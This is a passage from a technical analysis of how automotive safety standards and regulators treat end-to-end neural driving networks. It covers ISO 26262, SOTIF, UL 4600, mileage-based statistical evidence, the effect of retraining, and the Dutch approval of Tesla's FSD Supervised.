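Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262 defines controllability by "the timely reactions of the driver". Several of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops trucks that have no driver to rate. They propose instead rating how reliably the vehicle can hand over to a backup system in time and how easily other road users can predict what it will do. Neither rating is part of the standard yet.

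A supervised car is harder to rate than an empty one. The driver has the same 1.5 seconds as the network, but spends part of it waiting to see whether the car will brake by itself. If the car normally starts to brake 0.8 seconds after someone steps out, a driver who waits that long has 0.7 seconds left to realise that it isn't braking and press the pedal, which is less than most people need. On this reasoning, the frozen chip should be rated C3 even with a driver present, and the supervised car needs ASIL D as well.

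Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm analysed what happens if a Level 2 hands-off driving feature switches on where it shouldn't. They rated the event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, but gave it QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. In their own table, S2 and C2 produce QM only when exposure is low. Responsibility is also a poor measure of controllability, because a driver can be responsible for braking and still have too little time to do it. Their separate ISO 21448 analysis found a hazard in the same event, and they concluded that a QM rating doesn't show that an AI function is harmless.

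In 2017, Salay and colleagues raised the related concern that drivers may stop watching and lose some of their skill as assistance improves. People can then get hurt even though no part has malfunctioned. Salay and colleagues wanted ISO 26262 to include such cases in its definition of a hazard.

### Tracing requirements into a network

The biggest conflict is with Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software. It follows the V-model, in which engineers refine a safety goal into software requirements, then an architecture of components, and finally small units of code. They test the units, the components and the whole system against the matching requirements. In a modular car, engineers can turn the goal of not hitting pedestrians into a requirement for the detector, then write the detector's code and test it against that requirement. With a strict end-to-end network, they can still set the goal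 and test the whole car, but the network has no separate components to specify or test, so an auditor can't trace the pedestrian requirement to any particular part of it.

Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, analysed this problem in the first edition of the standard, from 2011. The standard is based on the assumption that engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour, but a learned component has a training set instead of a specification, and a training set is always incomplete. They doubted that anyone could fully specify even the task of recognising a pedestrian, since people seem to learn such categories partly from examples. They suggested relaxing the demand for complete specifications and using partial ones where possible, such as the fact that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. The 1.5-second braking deadline is also a partial specification, but for the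 whole car.

They were much less open to end-to-end learning. Using Nvidia's 2016 network as an example, they argued that such a system has no separate software units. Even if researchers find parts of the network that do distinct jobs, retraining it on slightly different data may rearrange them. They recommended that ISO 26262 allow machine learning only inside components. That would exclude a strict end-to-end network, though a design like Waymo's might still fit.

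Salay and colleagues also reviewed the 75 software techniques listed in Part 6, of which 34 apply to single units. Some of the unit techniques work unchanged on a learned component, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range. Others need adapting, such as peer walkthroughs of the code. About 40% do not apply at all, including a rule against using one variable name for several purposes. This figure probably understates the problem for Tesla and Wayve, because Salay and colleagues assumed that ordinary code still connects the learned components. An end-to-end network replaces that architecture too, so many of the other 41 techniques would also have nothing to apply to.

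### Why code coverage says so little

Structural code coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. It is valuable for hand-written software. For example, a planner might contain the rule "if a pedestrian is closer than the stopping distance, brake". If no test triggers the braking, the coverage tool reports an untested branch and the team knows which test to add.

The program that runs a neural network has hardly any branches of this kind. A typical unit in the network computes

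y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values come from the previous layer, and the w values and b are weights. The program repeats this one line for every such unit. A single photograph of an empty car park therefore runs all of the code. Some of the sums come out positive and others negative, so the photograph also exercises both outcomes of the "max". Coverage reaches 100% before the network has received an image of a pedestrian, and a network with random weights would get the same score. What the car does depends on the weights, and a coverage tool treats those as data.

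A team could instead count the combinations of on and off units that its tests produce. But 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰, and driving networks have far more units than that. Tests can reach only a tiny fraction of these combinations, and nobody knows which ones matter when a pedestrian is wearing a dark coat at dusk.

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on six workshops with automotive experts in Sweden and a 2017 survey of 49 practitioners, most of them from automotive and aerospace. Of those surveyed, 29 agreed that their organisation found it particularly difficult to verify machine-learning features, and only 10 thought it was well prepared for them. The workshop participants could not say whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a unit or a component, how much coverage would be enough, or whether a misclassification could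 count as a hardware failure with a permitted rate.

Borg and colleagues concluded that the standard "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks) and that the industry needed new standards more than amendments to the old one. The survey was small, its respondents were volunteers from the researchers' network and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be a machine-learning expert. The workshops also dealt with perception, where a team can at least specify the right answer for each image.

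*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the requirements in Part 6 of ISO 26262 one at a time and proposes changes or additions for components trained on labelled examples. These changes help a company with a learned pedestrian detector more than one that uses a single network for the whole driving task. Companies can also split an ASIL by giving the strict rating to a simpler component that supervises the network, but this only helps if that component catches the network's mistakes.

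### ISO 21448 and the dark coat

ISO 21448 fits the dusk collision much better because it covers hazards that arise even when a car works as built. The industry calls this subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The current edition of the standard dates from 2022.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the supplier Bosch, 2024) explains the standard's chain of causes. A functional insufficiency is a weakness in some part of the system, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes it. That part then produces a wrong output, which may or may not make the car behave hazardously. For example, if a detector mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that also means stop, the output is wrong but the car still stops.

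In the dusk case, the triggering condition is poor light combined with a dark coat, and the insufficiency is the network's weak response to people who barely stand out from the background. In a modular car, the wrong output would be a missing entry in the object list, and engineers could search for such gaps in thousands of ordinary recordings in which nobody was in danger. In a strict end-to-end network, the first readable wrong output is the late braking, so the team gets fewer warnings.

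ISO 21448 also sorts scenes by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them:

| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| **Known scene** | A light coat at noon, which the team has tested | A dark coat at dusk, after a test has revealed the late braking |
| **Unknown scene** | An untested street parade that the car would handle well | A dark coat at dusk, before anyone has tried it |

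The aim is to shrink the right-hand column. Testing turns unknown hazards into known ones, and the team then retrains the network or restricts where and when the car may drive. The developer must also show that the risk from the remaining unknown scenes is acceptable, and keep monitoring the cars on the road. None of this requires readable code. But retraining produces a new version that needs validating again, according to an industry document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. A scene therefore does not stay in the "known and safe" box automatically.

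How much risk is acceptable is a separate decision. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that developers can use, including that the new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces, that its benefits must outweigh any new risks, and that the developer must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. For example, a car that causes fewer deaths overall but hits more people in dark coats could meet the first principle but fail the third, if better dusk footage would have fixed the problem cheaply.

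The team then turns the overall criterion into targets for particular types of scene. Suppose the team accepts one failure to brake for a pedestrian at dusk per 100 million kilometres, and a car meets someone stepping out at dusk once every 10,000 kilometres. The network may then fail in at most one of every 10,000 such encounters. This is a valid written requirement for an end-to-end network, but a few hundred staged crossings would be far too few to show that the network meets it.

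ISO 21448 is harder to satisfy where it requires a team to find the triggering conditions. Abrecht and colleagues warn that different conditions can produce the same wrong output and need different remedies. The network may brake late because of the coat, because of glare from a low sun, or because the drivers it copied also braked late at dusk. Without intermediate outputs, the team has to separate these possibilities by varying the scene and watching how the car responds. The team also can't define "dusk" in terms of pixels, because the word covers a practically infinite number of images.

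The world also changes after a dataset is collected. Abrecht and colleagues note that many older datasets had no electric scooters, so a detector trained on them would probably have mistaken scooter riders for pedestrians. Their analysis covers only perception networks without memory or a feedback loop. A driving policy's actions affect its later inputs, so it can also fail in ways they did not consider.

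### ISO/PAS 8800 and requirements for data

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is less settled than a full ISO standard. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. A team identifies the hazards that the AI's behaviour could create, defines where the AI component begins and ends, checks the quality and coverage of the training and test data, and monitors the system in use.

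Data is the one thing in end-to-end development that engineers can specify in detail, and they can do so without writing a rule about when to brake. For the dusk case, a team might require 2,000 recordings of adults in dark clothing stepping off a kerb between 10 and 60 metres ahead, with at least 500 different people in 20 towns, and a separate set for testing.

But because the network copies the recorded drivers, a thorough data specification would also have to define which braking is good enough to copy. It might exclude any recording where the driver reacted after the 1.5-second deadline. The company would then have to write down some of the judgement that Elluswamy would rather leave to the data.

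Even good data doesn't prove that the network learned the right thing from it. Salay and colleagues point out that training fits a model to its training set by construction, so a good fit is not independent evidence of safety. The team still has to test the car on scenes left out of the training set.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, brings the other standards together for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It treats an AI algorithm as a software component that needs its own safety evidence, and covers monitoring, incidents and updates after release. It does not cover Tesla's supervised system, which is Level 2.

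### UL 4600 and the argument for safety

UL 4600 covers the safety case and leaves the engineering to the developer. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) cites other researchers' comparison that a team can read ISO 26262 as letting it assemble the safety case just before release, but can read UL 4600 as requiring it to build the product around the safety case from the start. Building around the safety case matters more when a company keeps retraining the network.

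Some claims in a safety case will turn out to be false, so UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a principal contributor to the standard, and Aaron Kane define these more strictly in Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Under their definition, an indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on whether the measurement meets the threshold.

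For the dusk pedestrian, the claim might be that the car brakes in time for adults who step off the kerb in poor light. The measurement would be the share of such encounters in which it brakes late, with a threshold of one in 10,000. If the fleet exceeds that threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct its safety case, even if no pedestrian was hit. One case of late braking may be within the threshold, so the company has to look at the whole fleet. Smooth cornering is usually not a safety indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

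An end-to-end network can supply indicators like this because they describe the car's behaviour. Earlier warnings are harder to obtain. Koopman gives the example of counting the pedestrians that a single sensor fails to detect, but a strict end-to-end network doesn't produce such a count. Tesla could take one from its network's side outputs, but only as a hint.

In 2019 Koopman, Kane and Black pointed out that a car may avoid a pedestrian in a test because it detected the person, or because it happened to choose a path that went elsewhere. They argued that a credible safety case has to show that the car passed because it was working safely. They also gave a hypothetical example of shortcut learning, a system that uses shirt colour to predict whether someone will step into the road. A test plan that never varies shirt colour would look complete but miss the fault. A team testing for dark coats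 would vary the clothing, but the network may depend on something no test designer would think of. UL 4600 can accept an end-to-end network, but on Koopman's account of a good argument, the developer would need evidence of why the network behaves as it does, which is the hardest kind to get.

Koopman and Beth Osyk also looked at safety cases for road tests supervised by a human. Such a case has to prove that the supervisor is alert enough to respond in time and deals with failures properly, and that the failures are of a kind people can handle. They warned that supervision can get harder as the system improves. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one mistake in 100. One mistake then gets through every 100,000 miles. If the car becomes a hundred times better but the driver, who now has almost nothing to do, misses half of its mistakes, one gets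 through every 200,000 miles, which is only a twofold improvement. These numbers are invented, but they show why a controllability rating from an early version may not suit a later one.

UL 4600 lets the developer choose the claims, the thresholds and much of the evidence, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different rates of late braking at dusk.

### A partial safety case for Wayve

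The most detailed published attempt to fit an end-to-end system into these standards is a 2025 paper by Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues at the University of Warwick, with one co-author from Wayve. They developed a safety case template and filled in part of it for Wayve's single-network system. The template uses ISO 26262 and several other standards to divide the work into requirements, testing and operation, then examines the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment at each stage. A complete version would have at least 150 sub-arguments.

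Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues published three parts of the Wayve safety case. The first lists requirements documents and the reports for checking them. The second covers the people who run the tests, with their CVs as evidence. The third describes procedures for monitoring and updating the cars after release. All of this belongs in a safety case, but none of it shows how the car drives. The paper demonstrates that an end-to-end system can have the paperwork that the standards require, but they say it is difficult to justify such a system by standards alone because the technology lacks validated standards. The paper is not an independent assessment or a certificate. Tesla has published nothing comparable for FSD.

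### Who requires any of this

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which by law must be specific and objective. As of March 2026, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley. Following ISO 26262 or UL 4600 was voluntary. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand the federal regulator's authority over automated vehicles and replace the current mix of state rules.

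Elsewhere, safety cases are becoming compulsory. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a UN forum had adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. There are two because countries belong to two different treaties, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the regulations as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under its treaty's procedure, No. 185 takes effect on the date it specifies, except in countries that object or choose to wait (United Nations, 2026). Countries decide whether to put No. 26 into national law, and Sidley thought the United States almost certainly would not.

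Under these rules, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system and present a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also use credible test methods (including simulators), fit equipment that records safety data, and monitor and report on their cars after release. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

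The draft text that Sidley analysed set no measurable performance thresholds and prescribed no technology. It required, for example, that the driving behaviour of an automated driving system (ADS) "shall not cause a collision". Few safety rules would suit an end-to-end network better. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said that the country's own regulation would build on the draft and add more detailed provisions, so the same network may face stricter demands there.

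The UN rules apply from Level 3 upwards, so they do not cover a supervised Tesla that brakes late at dusk. The Netherlands approved Tesla's supervised system under separate rules for driver assistance.

### What "unreasonable risk" leaves open

Both the car industry and the UN rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Loba and colleagues call the word "safety" an "open signifier", meaning that people use it to mean different things. One proposal made during the drafting of the UN guidance, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, counts a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity "present an unreasonable risk". This test is circular, and a company could not use it to decide whether one late braking in 10,000 dusk encounters is too many.

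Koopman's criticism is more practical. In 2020 he and Michael Wagner, who ran the safety company Edge Case Research, wrote that nobody knows how to prove that technology based on machine learning will be safe. When a company releases a car, it can establish only that the car appears safe, because the worst events are too rare to measure beforehand. So a company that claims its car poses no unreasonable risk is partly claiming that it deserves trust. Koopman and Wagner would base that trust on whether the company has tested as far as testing can go, followed rigorous engineering standards, learned from its cars in use and been open about safety.

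Supporters of the new rules reply that standards were never meant to prescribe a design. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick, a co-author of the Wayve paper, praised the UN regulation as "technology neutral" in the university's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). This is a fair answer to anyone who wants the rules to ban end-to-end networks. UL 4600 and the UN rules don't prescribe a design, but ISO 26262 comes closer to doing so, because its Part 6 calls for small components and particular coding techniques. The reply also doesn't address Koopman's complaint, which is about missing evidence and would also apply to a modular car with learned perception.

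Even a technology-neutral rule can be harder for one design to meet than another. Under another proposal for the UN guidance, a manufacturer whose vehicle has a collision during testing before approval would have to analyse the root cause and, if the driving system contributed, show that it had dealt with the causes. After a dusk collision on a test track, a team with a modular system could show that the object was missing from the object list and that it had retrained the detector. Tesla or Wayve could show that the retrained network now brakes in time in that scene and in many variations of it, and the approval authority would have to decide whether that counts as having found the cause.

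## How much driving proves safety, and what retraining does to the proof

A team can show how often its network brakes in time even if it can't show why. The simplest such evidence is a long distance driven without a failure, and a short calculation gives the distance needed.

### How many miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails on average r times per mile, and each failure happens independently of the others. The probability that it drives n miles without a failure is then

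e^(−rn)

A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. A million failure-free miles is therefore weak evidence that a car is safer than that.

To rule out a failure rate of r or worse, an assessor needs a distance that such a car would be very unlikely to complete without a failure. If the assessor wants confidence C, the probability of a clean record can be at most 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

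n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles, a team needs about three million miles without a failure. The factor of three is −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to US road deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the required distance is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

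Even a car twice as safe as the American average has only a 22% chance of passing this test by covering 275 million miles without a death. A car that only matches the average has a 5% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would fall short of the 275 million needed even if none of them had involved a death. Tesla's 10 billion miles with FSD are more than enough, but a human supervised nearly all of them. Both companies also changed their software many times during those miles.

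The formula applies to encounters as well as miles. Showing that the policy brakes late in at most 1 in 10,000 dusk encounters requires about 30,000 consecutive encounters with timely braking. At one encounter per 10,000 km, that takes about 300 million km of driving.

### Why new weights restart the count

The calculation assumes that r describes a system that doesn't change. Retraining changes the weights, which produces a different driving function with its own unknown failure rate. A team with a modular system can keep the test record of any module it doesn't change, but in a single network any change can affect all of the driving, so in principle the count restarts at zero with every release.

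This matters less to Tesla than to a company with a small fleet. If each of the 1.3 million vehicles running Tesla's software used it for 20 miles a day, the fleet would cover 275 million miles in about 11 days. Tesla could measure a new version's record quickly, but only after releasing it to the public and with drivers supervising.

Discarding the old driving record after retraining is also too pessimistic in many cases. If a network has driven a very long way safely and engineers retrain it lightly, most people would trust it more than one that has never left the laboratory. But it is hard to say how much of the old record still counts.

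### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and other reliability researchers have developed conservative Bayesian inference for this kind of problem. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires an assessor to say in advance how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can really justify for a driving network. With the conservative method, the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable answer consistent with them.

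Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a theorem that covers the case with no failures. Suppose the assessor is willing to say, with probability a, that the failure rate is no higher than a strict target ε. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that it is no higher than a looser limit b. In the worst case, a good system sits exactly at ε and a bad one just above b. For small failure rates, the confidence after n clean kilometres is then at least

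a ÷ (a + (1 − a) e^(−(b − ε)n))

If b is one serious failure per million kilometres and ε is one per ten million, the basic formula gives a requirement of 3 million kilometres without a serious failure. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the system meets the strict target needs only 830,000. One who starts out 50% sure needs about 3.3 million, slightly more than under the basic formula, because the method uses the least favourable assumptions about everything the assessor did not state.

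A simplified extension covers retraining. Suppose the old version's record makes an assessor 95% sure that it met the strict target. To apply that record to the new version, the assessor also needs some confidence that the new version is no worse. If that confidence is 90%, the chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15% (5% plus 10%), so the assessor can be at least 85% sure that the new version also meets the target.

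| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Starting confidence in the new version | Clean driving still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none |
| 90% | 85% | 1.3 million km |
| 75% | 70% | 2.3 million km |
| 60% | 55% | 3.0 million km |

At 60%, the old record saves nothing, so its value depends almost entirely on how sure the assessor can be that retraining did no harm. That is hard to establish. A team can check for regressions by running the new network on its library of old failures, but the strict target concerns an event that happens once in ten million kilometres, possibly in a scene that nobody has recorded. The assessor therefore has to rely partly on judgement about how retraining usually goes.

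According to Salako and Muhammad's account of the wider literature, some methods combine a record of safe driving before a change with evidence that the change improved the system. Another relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults, which would be hard to defend for a driving network. Bishop and colleagues instead proposed releasing a system in stages. A small fleet drives first, so few people are exposed while there is little evidence, and if its record is clean, that record supports a somewhat larger release. This limits the harm from a bad version without requiring proof beforehand that the version is good.

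### How the Netherlands approved FSD Supervised

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, had to decide how much driving was enough before Tesla could offer FSD to European drivers. In Europe, unlike the United States, an authority has to approve a car before it goes on the road.

RDW used two legal routes together. The first, UN Regulation 171, covers "driver control assistance systems", the regulatory term for Level 2. Tesla's system also has functions that the regulation does not yet cover. According to *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), the system appears to go beyond even the next set of amendments. For the functions outside Regulation 171, Tesla needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, which allows new technology that existing rules do not cover. Tesla submitted documents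 on more than 400 requirements under the two routes, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*.

RDW granted the approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of examination. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after questions in parliament that June, describes the examination. RDW staff tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic and extreme weather, and made more than 1,000 test runs. They also used data from 1.8 million km that cars had driven with the system in Europe. Tesla had collected at least some of these data, so RDW checked the method of collection and had its own experts review Tesla's statistics. When the approval was announced, Electrek reported the distance as 1.6 million km, along with 4,500 track scenarios and 13,000 rides with customers.

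RDW compared the test cars with Tesla's most recent models driving without FSD Supervised. Tesla had given regulators a much weaker comparison, telling them that cars using FSD travel more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, according to a Reuters investigation described in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026). A new Tesla differs from the average American car in many ways besides FSD, and comparing it with other new Teslas removes most of those differences. RDW's comparison does not remove differences between drivers, and people driving test cars may watch the road more closely than ordinary owners do.

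The infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament that Tesla's figures were open to question but that RDW had not based its decision on them. He would not promise to release RDW's evidence, some of which might be commercially sensitive (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur* transcript). The Next Web's *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (2026) reported that RDW had sealed its safety review at Tesla's request. Outsiders therefore can't check which events RDW counted in the comparison or how large the difference was.

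RDW's public conclusion also became weaker. In April RDW wrote that the system was "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June that it was "at least as safe". Both times RDW attributed this to strict driver monitoring, so the claim is about the driver and the network together. ETSC (2026) replied that there was no public evidence of a safety benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance equipment EU law already requires. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over months of ordinary use.

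RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. RDW said that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

### What the Dutch distances can rule out

With 95% confidence, 1.8 million km without a failure rules out a failure rate above one per 600,000 km, and 24 million km without a failure rules out a rate above one per 8 million km. If RDW had repeated the same scene in all 1,000 of its test runs without a failure, that would rule out a failure rate above about one in 330 runs for that scene. RDW spread its testing over many conditions, so the limit for any one scene is weaker.

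For estimating a death rate, 24 million km is very little driving. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles is 442 million km, about 18 times as far. At the American death rate they used, ordinary drivers would average 0.16 deaths over 24 million km and have an 85% chance of causing none. At its average pace up to mid-June, the fleet would need about 3.4 years to reach 442 million km, or less with more cars. Under the formula, the same network would have to drive the whole distance.

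The distance would be better evidence about ordinary crashes if RDW explained what "relevant" means. In the figures Kalra and Paddock used, Americans reported about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, which would come to 28 crashes in 24 million km. Even if new Teslas in the Netherlands crashed only a quarter as often, we would expect seven crashes, and the chance of none would be about one in a thousand. It seems much more likely that "relevant" leaves some crashes out than that the drivers and the system avoided almost every crash, including those that other people cause.

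By November RDW had changed its claim again. According to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026), RDW said it had not needed to intervene over relevant incidents since April. This describes only RDW's own actions, so it could be true however many minor crashes occurred. ETSC had also pointed out in June that Dutch drivers had filmed the system crossing solid lane lines. Either those cases were not reported to RDW or RDW did not count them as relevant incidents.

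Human supervision further weakens the evidence about the network itself. If drivers miss one in every 100 of its dangerous mistakes and correct the rest, a limit of one incident per 8 million km allows the network to make a dangerous mistake every 80,000 km. If drivers miss only one in 1,000, it could make one every 8,000 km. Without a figure for how many mistakes drivers catch, the clean record sets no limit on how often the network would fail without a supervising driver.

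The fleet's driving record is also too short to prove safety for the pedestrian at dusk. At one encounter per 10,000 km, the fleet would have had about 2,400 encounters by mid-June. If the network had braked in time in all of them, that would rule out only failure rates above one in 800, and the target is one in 10,000. But the driver may have braked first in some of those encounters, and then nobody would know whether the network would have braked in time.

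### Evidence from smaller failures

Developers can reasonably answer Kalra and Paddock by counting events that happen more often than deaths. At the American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula requires 3.9 million miles without an injury. For reported crashes of any kind, it requires 1.6 million miles without a crash. The Dutch fleet had driven about 15 million miles by mid-June, so a full count of its crashes would already give a useful estimate. Near misses and sudden braking are more common still, so a large fleet could use them to compare a retrained network with the old one within days.

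This works for deaths only if minor and fatal failures rise and fall together. For human drivers, the figures above imply about 174 reported crashes for each death, but a network may have a very different ratio. Suppose that over 100 million miles it has 95 crashes, half the human number, because it never gets tired or looks at a phone. Suppose it also fails completely in one rare scene, such as a person in a dark coat at dusk, and kills two people where human drivers would have killed one. Testers would soon have convincing evidence that it crashes less often than human drivers, even though it kills twice as many people.

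A serious failure could be hard to recognise in its milder form. The Next Web reported that in two US crashes in October 2025, Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes and other vehicles hit them from behind, killing both Tesla drivers. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver assistance system was engaged, but not whether it was FSD or the older Autopilot, and the reports don't establish why the cars stopped. The same kind of crash at low speed in town would look like an ordinary rear-end collision in which the other driver was at fault.

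Counting smaller failures is still worthwhile because a retrained network that has more of them is probably worse, but a low count is much weaker evidence that deaths will be rare.

### What a vague record does to the estimate

In an August 2026 study, Salako and Muhammad examined how much detail a record needs. They considered an onboard monitor that either allows a planned path or steps in. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but a crude log might record only that it failed.

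In their example, the assessor starts out 90% sure that the monitor makes a mistake in no more than about one in 9 billion decisions, and wants to reach 95% confidence in a looser limit. The crude log is as good as the detailed one until there is a failure. But after about 900 billion clean decisions and one mistake, an assessor who knows the type of mistake needs about 10 trillion more clean decisions to become confident again, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor with the crude log would ask for. Under a weaker starting assumption, no amount of further clean driving is enough to restore that confidence.

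The reason is that one mistake can reveal a lot about the monitor. Suppose good monitors almost never raise false alarms, and their few mistakes are missed dangers. A false alarm is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't a good one. An assessor who is told only that there was "one failure" doesn't know it was a false alarm, and will be too confident in the monitor. Salako and Muhammad recommend working out the result for every possible mix of mistakes and using the worst result.

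They also tested the assumption that failures are independent. When the assessor had some doubt about this assumption, confidence first rose with more clean driving and then started to fall. A long clean run can also come from a long stretch of easy conditions. The 24 million Dutch kilometres were all driven between 10 April and mid-June, when evenings are long and roads are rarely icy, so a winter of driving would add more evidence than the same distance in another spring.

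The numbers in the study are invented. They describe decisions by one component, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into kilometres or crashes. They also assume that the log counts failures correctly. The Dutch record may be worse than their crude log, since an undefined term like "relevant incidents" can hide whether a failure happened. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging the software version with every decision, which matters for Tesla in particular because they say their results apply only between significant software updates.

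### Which software the approval covers

RDW approved software version 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). The enthusiast site TeslaMagz identified the driving software in that version as FSD 14.2.2.5. RDW says the European and American versions are not directly comparable. If so, Tesla can't simply add its billions of American miles to the Dutch record.

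Tesla must check any significant update with RDW before releasing it, according to Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* (2026). In November RDW approved a set of changes Tesla had requested. Drivers can now let the car exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, as Afonso reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW found that the changes would not harm the car's driving. RDW left the approval document unchanged and informed nine other countries that had adopted it.

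An assessor can work out roughly what a lower speed setting will do, but new weights are much harder to judge. The Next Web reported in April that Elon Musk had described version 15 as having ten times as many parameters as the previous network. RDW has not publicly explained when an update counts as significant, or how much new driving it would want for a retrained network. If it asked for another 1.8 million km and the car drove them without a failure, that would again rule out only failure rates worse than one per 600,000 km.

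### The European vote

On 5 December 2026 the approval was still provisional, both in the Netherlands and elsewhere. Nearly a dozen other EU countries, most of them small, had adopted it, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Lithuania, Estonia, Belgium and Denmark were among the first, and Finland followed in November. RDW has said it will contact the authorities in any of these countries if something goes wrong there, as ETSC (2026) reported from a meeting in July.

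The responsible EU committee discussed the system at two meetings without voting. Faisal (2026) reported in *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* that the Commission's draft agenda for the next meeting includes a possible vote. Approval requires votes in favour from at least 15 of the 27 countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backed approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). France, which had been among the strongest critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote yes, and asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads.

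Accounts differ on what happens if the vote fails. In late 2025 RDW wrote that without a majority the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands and that other countries could still decide for themselves. Claims Journal reported that a rejection would cancel the national approvals, including the Dutch one. RDW may have been describing a vote that falls short of a majority, and Claims Journal a formal refusal.

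The system may also change again before any EU-wide approval. In December, Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission had confirmed Tesla must first make further safety changes. If those changes require new weights, European drivers will receive a different version from the one that drove the 24 million km.

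## Whether simulation can stand in for the road

A simulator can put a new version of the network through a million dusk crossings before any customer drives it, then repeat the same crossings for the next version. That would solve much of the problem that retraining creates for road evidence, if a network that brakes in time in the simulator also does so on the road. A modular planner can be tested with boxes moving on a map, but an end-to-end policy needs realistic video that changes as the car moves, which is hard to make.

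### Why matching the recorded driver is not enough

The easiest test is an open-loop comparison of the network's steering with recorded driving, which needs no simulator. If the network steers slightly to the right, the next frame still shows the car in the middle of the lane, where the driver kept it. In a closed-loop test, the next frame shows the result of the network's own steering. Small errors can then take the car into positions absent from the recordings, where the network is likely to make larger errors.

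Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose a network makes a mistake in a share ε of the recorded moments, and a drive lasts T steps. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar and it keeps making mistakes until the drive ends. Compared with the human driver, the expected number of extra bad steps is then at most

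T²ε

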